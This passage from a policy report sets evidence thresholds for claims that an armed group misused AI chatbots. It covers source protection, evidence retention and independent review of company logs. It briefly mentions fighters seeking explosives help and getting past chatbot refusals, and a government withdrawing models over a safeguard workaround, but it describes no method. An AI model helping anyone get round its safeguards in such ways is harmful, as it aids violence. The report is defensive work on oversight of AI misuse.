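| Preserve and search logs, or retest a model | AI was used | One speaker with plausible access, and a detail to look for |
| Warn other companies or governments in private | AI was used, or its use was organised | A first-hand account with the disclosure list attached |
| Publish what former members said | The members said it | A completed list for every main claim, including failed checks |
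| State publicly that a group used a named product | AI was used | A device, log or court record that does not depend on the speakers |
| State that AI made a group more effective | It improved results | A comparison with similar work done without AI |
| Restrict products by law | Usually that it improved results, or that the practice is widespread | Several kinds of evidence, from more than one group, that companies and critics can challenge |

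A rule that companies must keep certain records, or answer a regulator's questions about a suspected user account, does much less harm than a ban if the testimony behind it turns out to be false. Lawmakers could reasonably adopt such a rule on weaker evidence, partly because it would help produce stronger evidence. Police should act on a single credible report of an imminent attack, as they already do.

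Governments sometimes act before the evidence is agreed. On 12 June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, arguing that the trigger was a narrow way around its safeguards. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), national security expert Rebecca Hersman lists the lack of standard processes among the difficulties. A dispute over what a former fighter remembered would be harder to resolve than Anthropic's, which concerned a technical weakness that both sides could examine.

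Thresholds can also fail by being too strict. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for escalating AI incidents against ten real and constructed cases. They found that such criteria depend on supporting infrastructure, including clear definitions, and that common design features cause them to systematically miss incidents.

The thresholds proposed here give the right results when applied to two past cases. Curveball's reports would have justified looking for mobile laboratories but not telling the Security Council that they existed, because no independent evidence showed that they did. Chaudhry's confession would have led to a search of his travel records but not to a 12-part podcast built around him.

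Even if the Boko Haram interviewees are correct, their claims will stay below the threshold for a public statement indefinitely unless a company or army releases a log or device. The best remedy is to put pressure on the people who hold the evidence, not to lower the threshold. Companies that receive a credible lead should have to report whether they searched, which period they covered and what they found, even if they found nothing.

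### Protecting the people who speak

The disclosure list could put interviewees in danger. According to ISS, many former Boko Haram fighters live in their communities without supervision and still pass information to active ones, and others have rejoined the group with information and contacts. Someone who reads that a researcher interviewed "a former commander of a 23-person JAS unit, in Hausa, through a Maiduguri vigilante, in May 2025" may know who it was.

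This is a serious objection, because the details that show how a speaker knew something are often the ones that identify him. Researchers can reduce the risk by publishing categories and ranges. For example, "a commander or technical specialist who worked with the unit" still conveys that he had direct access. They can report interviewees' language, route and custody as totals for the whole group, and give full details only to a reviewer. A simple rule would be to publish no combination of details that fits fewer than five living people. The number five is arbitrary, and in a small unit the rule would often force a researcher to leave out the speaker's role.

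Pseudonyms involve the same trade-off. If Juelich's report uses "Munzir" for the same man throughout, readers can count how many claims depend on him, but they can also combine everything he said into a profile. A researcher could avoid the trade-off by using a different label in each chapter and publishing a table of how many claims each unnamed speaker supports.

Researchers cannot guarantee confidentiality beyond what the law protects. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their interviews confidential until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings on behalf of British investigators, and police in Northern Ireland eventually obtained them. Anyone who collects testimony from armed group members should therefore avoid creating records that would identify a speaker, and should not send names to a reviewer. Researchers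 who cannot safely disclose something should list it as "withheld for safety", so that readers can distinguish it from "not known".

### Harmful detail and delay

Reports of AI misuse can teach readers how to repeat it. The disclosure list need not include the fighters' questions, their methods for getting past refusals, or the chatbot's answers. It is enough to tell the public that members sought help with explosives and that the tool sometimes refused. Companies and vetted testers may need more detail, which researchers can share privately.

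Comparisons between products also need care. Identifying the chatbot with the weakest safeguards helps customers and regulators, but it also helps fighters choose which one to use. Researchers can give the company time to fix a weakness before they name its product. If the company does nothing, the public interest in naming the product becomes stronger.

Some researchers and officials will object that the list would delay urgent warnings. Interviewers can avoid much of this delay by recording the language, the introduction and any payment on the day of the interview. Outside checks take longer, but a private warning does not have to wait for them. In emergencies, ICD 206 allows an agency to issue a report without full sourcing but requires it to reissue the report with the sourcing within 30 days. Journalists and companies could adopt the same limit and mark the first version "sourcing to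 follow".

Evidence is also lost through delay. ICD 206 requires analysts to keep a record of any source that might vanish, such as an online posting or a phone conversation, for at least one year, which is too short for this subject. Juelich published in July 2026 about events mostly from 2023 and 2024, so a company that had kept a suspicious account's records for a year would already have deleted them. Longer storage reduces privacy, which is a reason to limit it to accounts that someone has specifically flagged.

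### Who should judge the companies' evidence?

AI companies hold the best evidence about their own products and have the most to lose from it. Google's statement about the Boko Haram interviews left unclear which chatbot responses its experts had reviewed. Companies should also complete a version of the disclosure list, covering which accounts and dates they searched, who judged the results, and what they could not see. Researchers and governments have interests too, since a dramatic finding can bring them attention, funding or new powers, and no party should judge the evidence alone.

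Confidential review by a third party would help most with this objection. The reviewer could read anonymised transcripts, send the company search terms drawn from them, and inspect the results. The company would not learn who had spoken, and the researcher would not see customers' conversations. The reviewer would then publish a short statement, such as "The company's records support the claim that several people shared one account in 2024. They contain nothing about the trench."

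Of the proposed bodies that could take on part of this work, Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center comes closest to bringing testimony and logs together. Cleared officials and company representatives would combine company data, classified reporting and interviews like Juelich's, which Hersman told the Washington Examiner are now in "very different locations". They would also assess the threat and run classified tests of models.

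Less ambitious channels already exist or are planned. GIFCT, an industry body that works against terrorist use of the internet, runs a group of investigators from its member companies that met monthly in 2025 (GIFCT, 2025). The US government also plans an information-sharing centre for AI security, which Cybersecurity Dive reports companies would probably use to exchange information about threats and brief officials. According to Axios, Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its models for dangerous abilities, asked lawmakers for "good and quick and sensitive channels".

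None of these arrangements is independent enough as it stands. An industry group would leave companies judging one another's evidence. A classified centre could reach sound conclusions, but outsiders could not check them, just as the public could not check the case against Iraq. Both might also neglect conflicts far from the United States. A 2025 bill text from the House Homeland Security Committee would have the Department of Homeland Security review information about terrorist groups' use of generative AI, but only where they threaten the United States. That limit could exclude Boko Haram, which mainly kills people in Nigeria and its neighbours.

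The panel that reviews testimony should have no power to prosecute the people who testify or to regulate companies. American pilots, for example, report safety problems confidentially to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator, which could punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats reporters' anonymity and the choice of who receives reports as basic design decisions. A university or an international body could play NASA's role if governments and companies agreed to cooperate with it. For Boko Haram testimony, the panel would need Nigerian members and at least one Hausa or Kanuri speaker to check the interpreter's choices.

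Even if everyone cooperates, the reviewer may conclude only that the evidence is missing. That conclusion would still be worth publishing, because readers could then distinguish a claim that failed a check from one that nobody could test.
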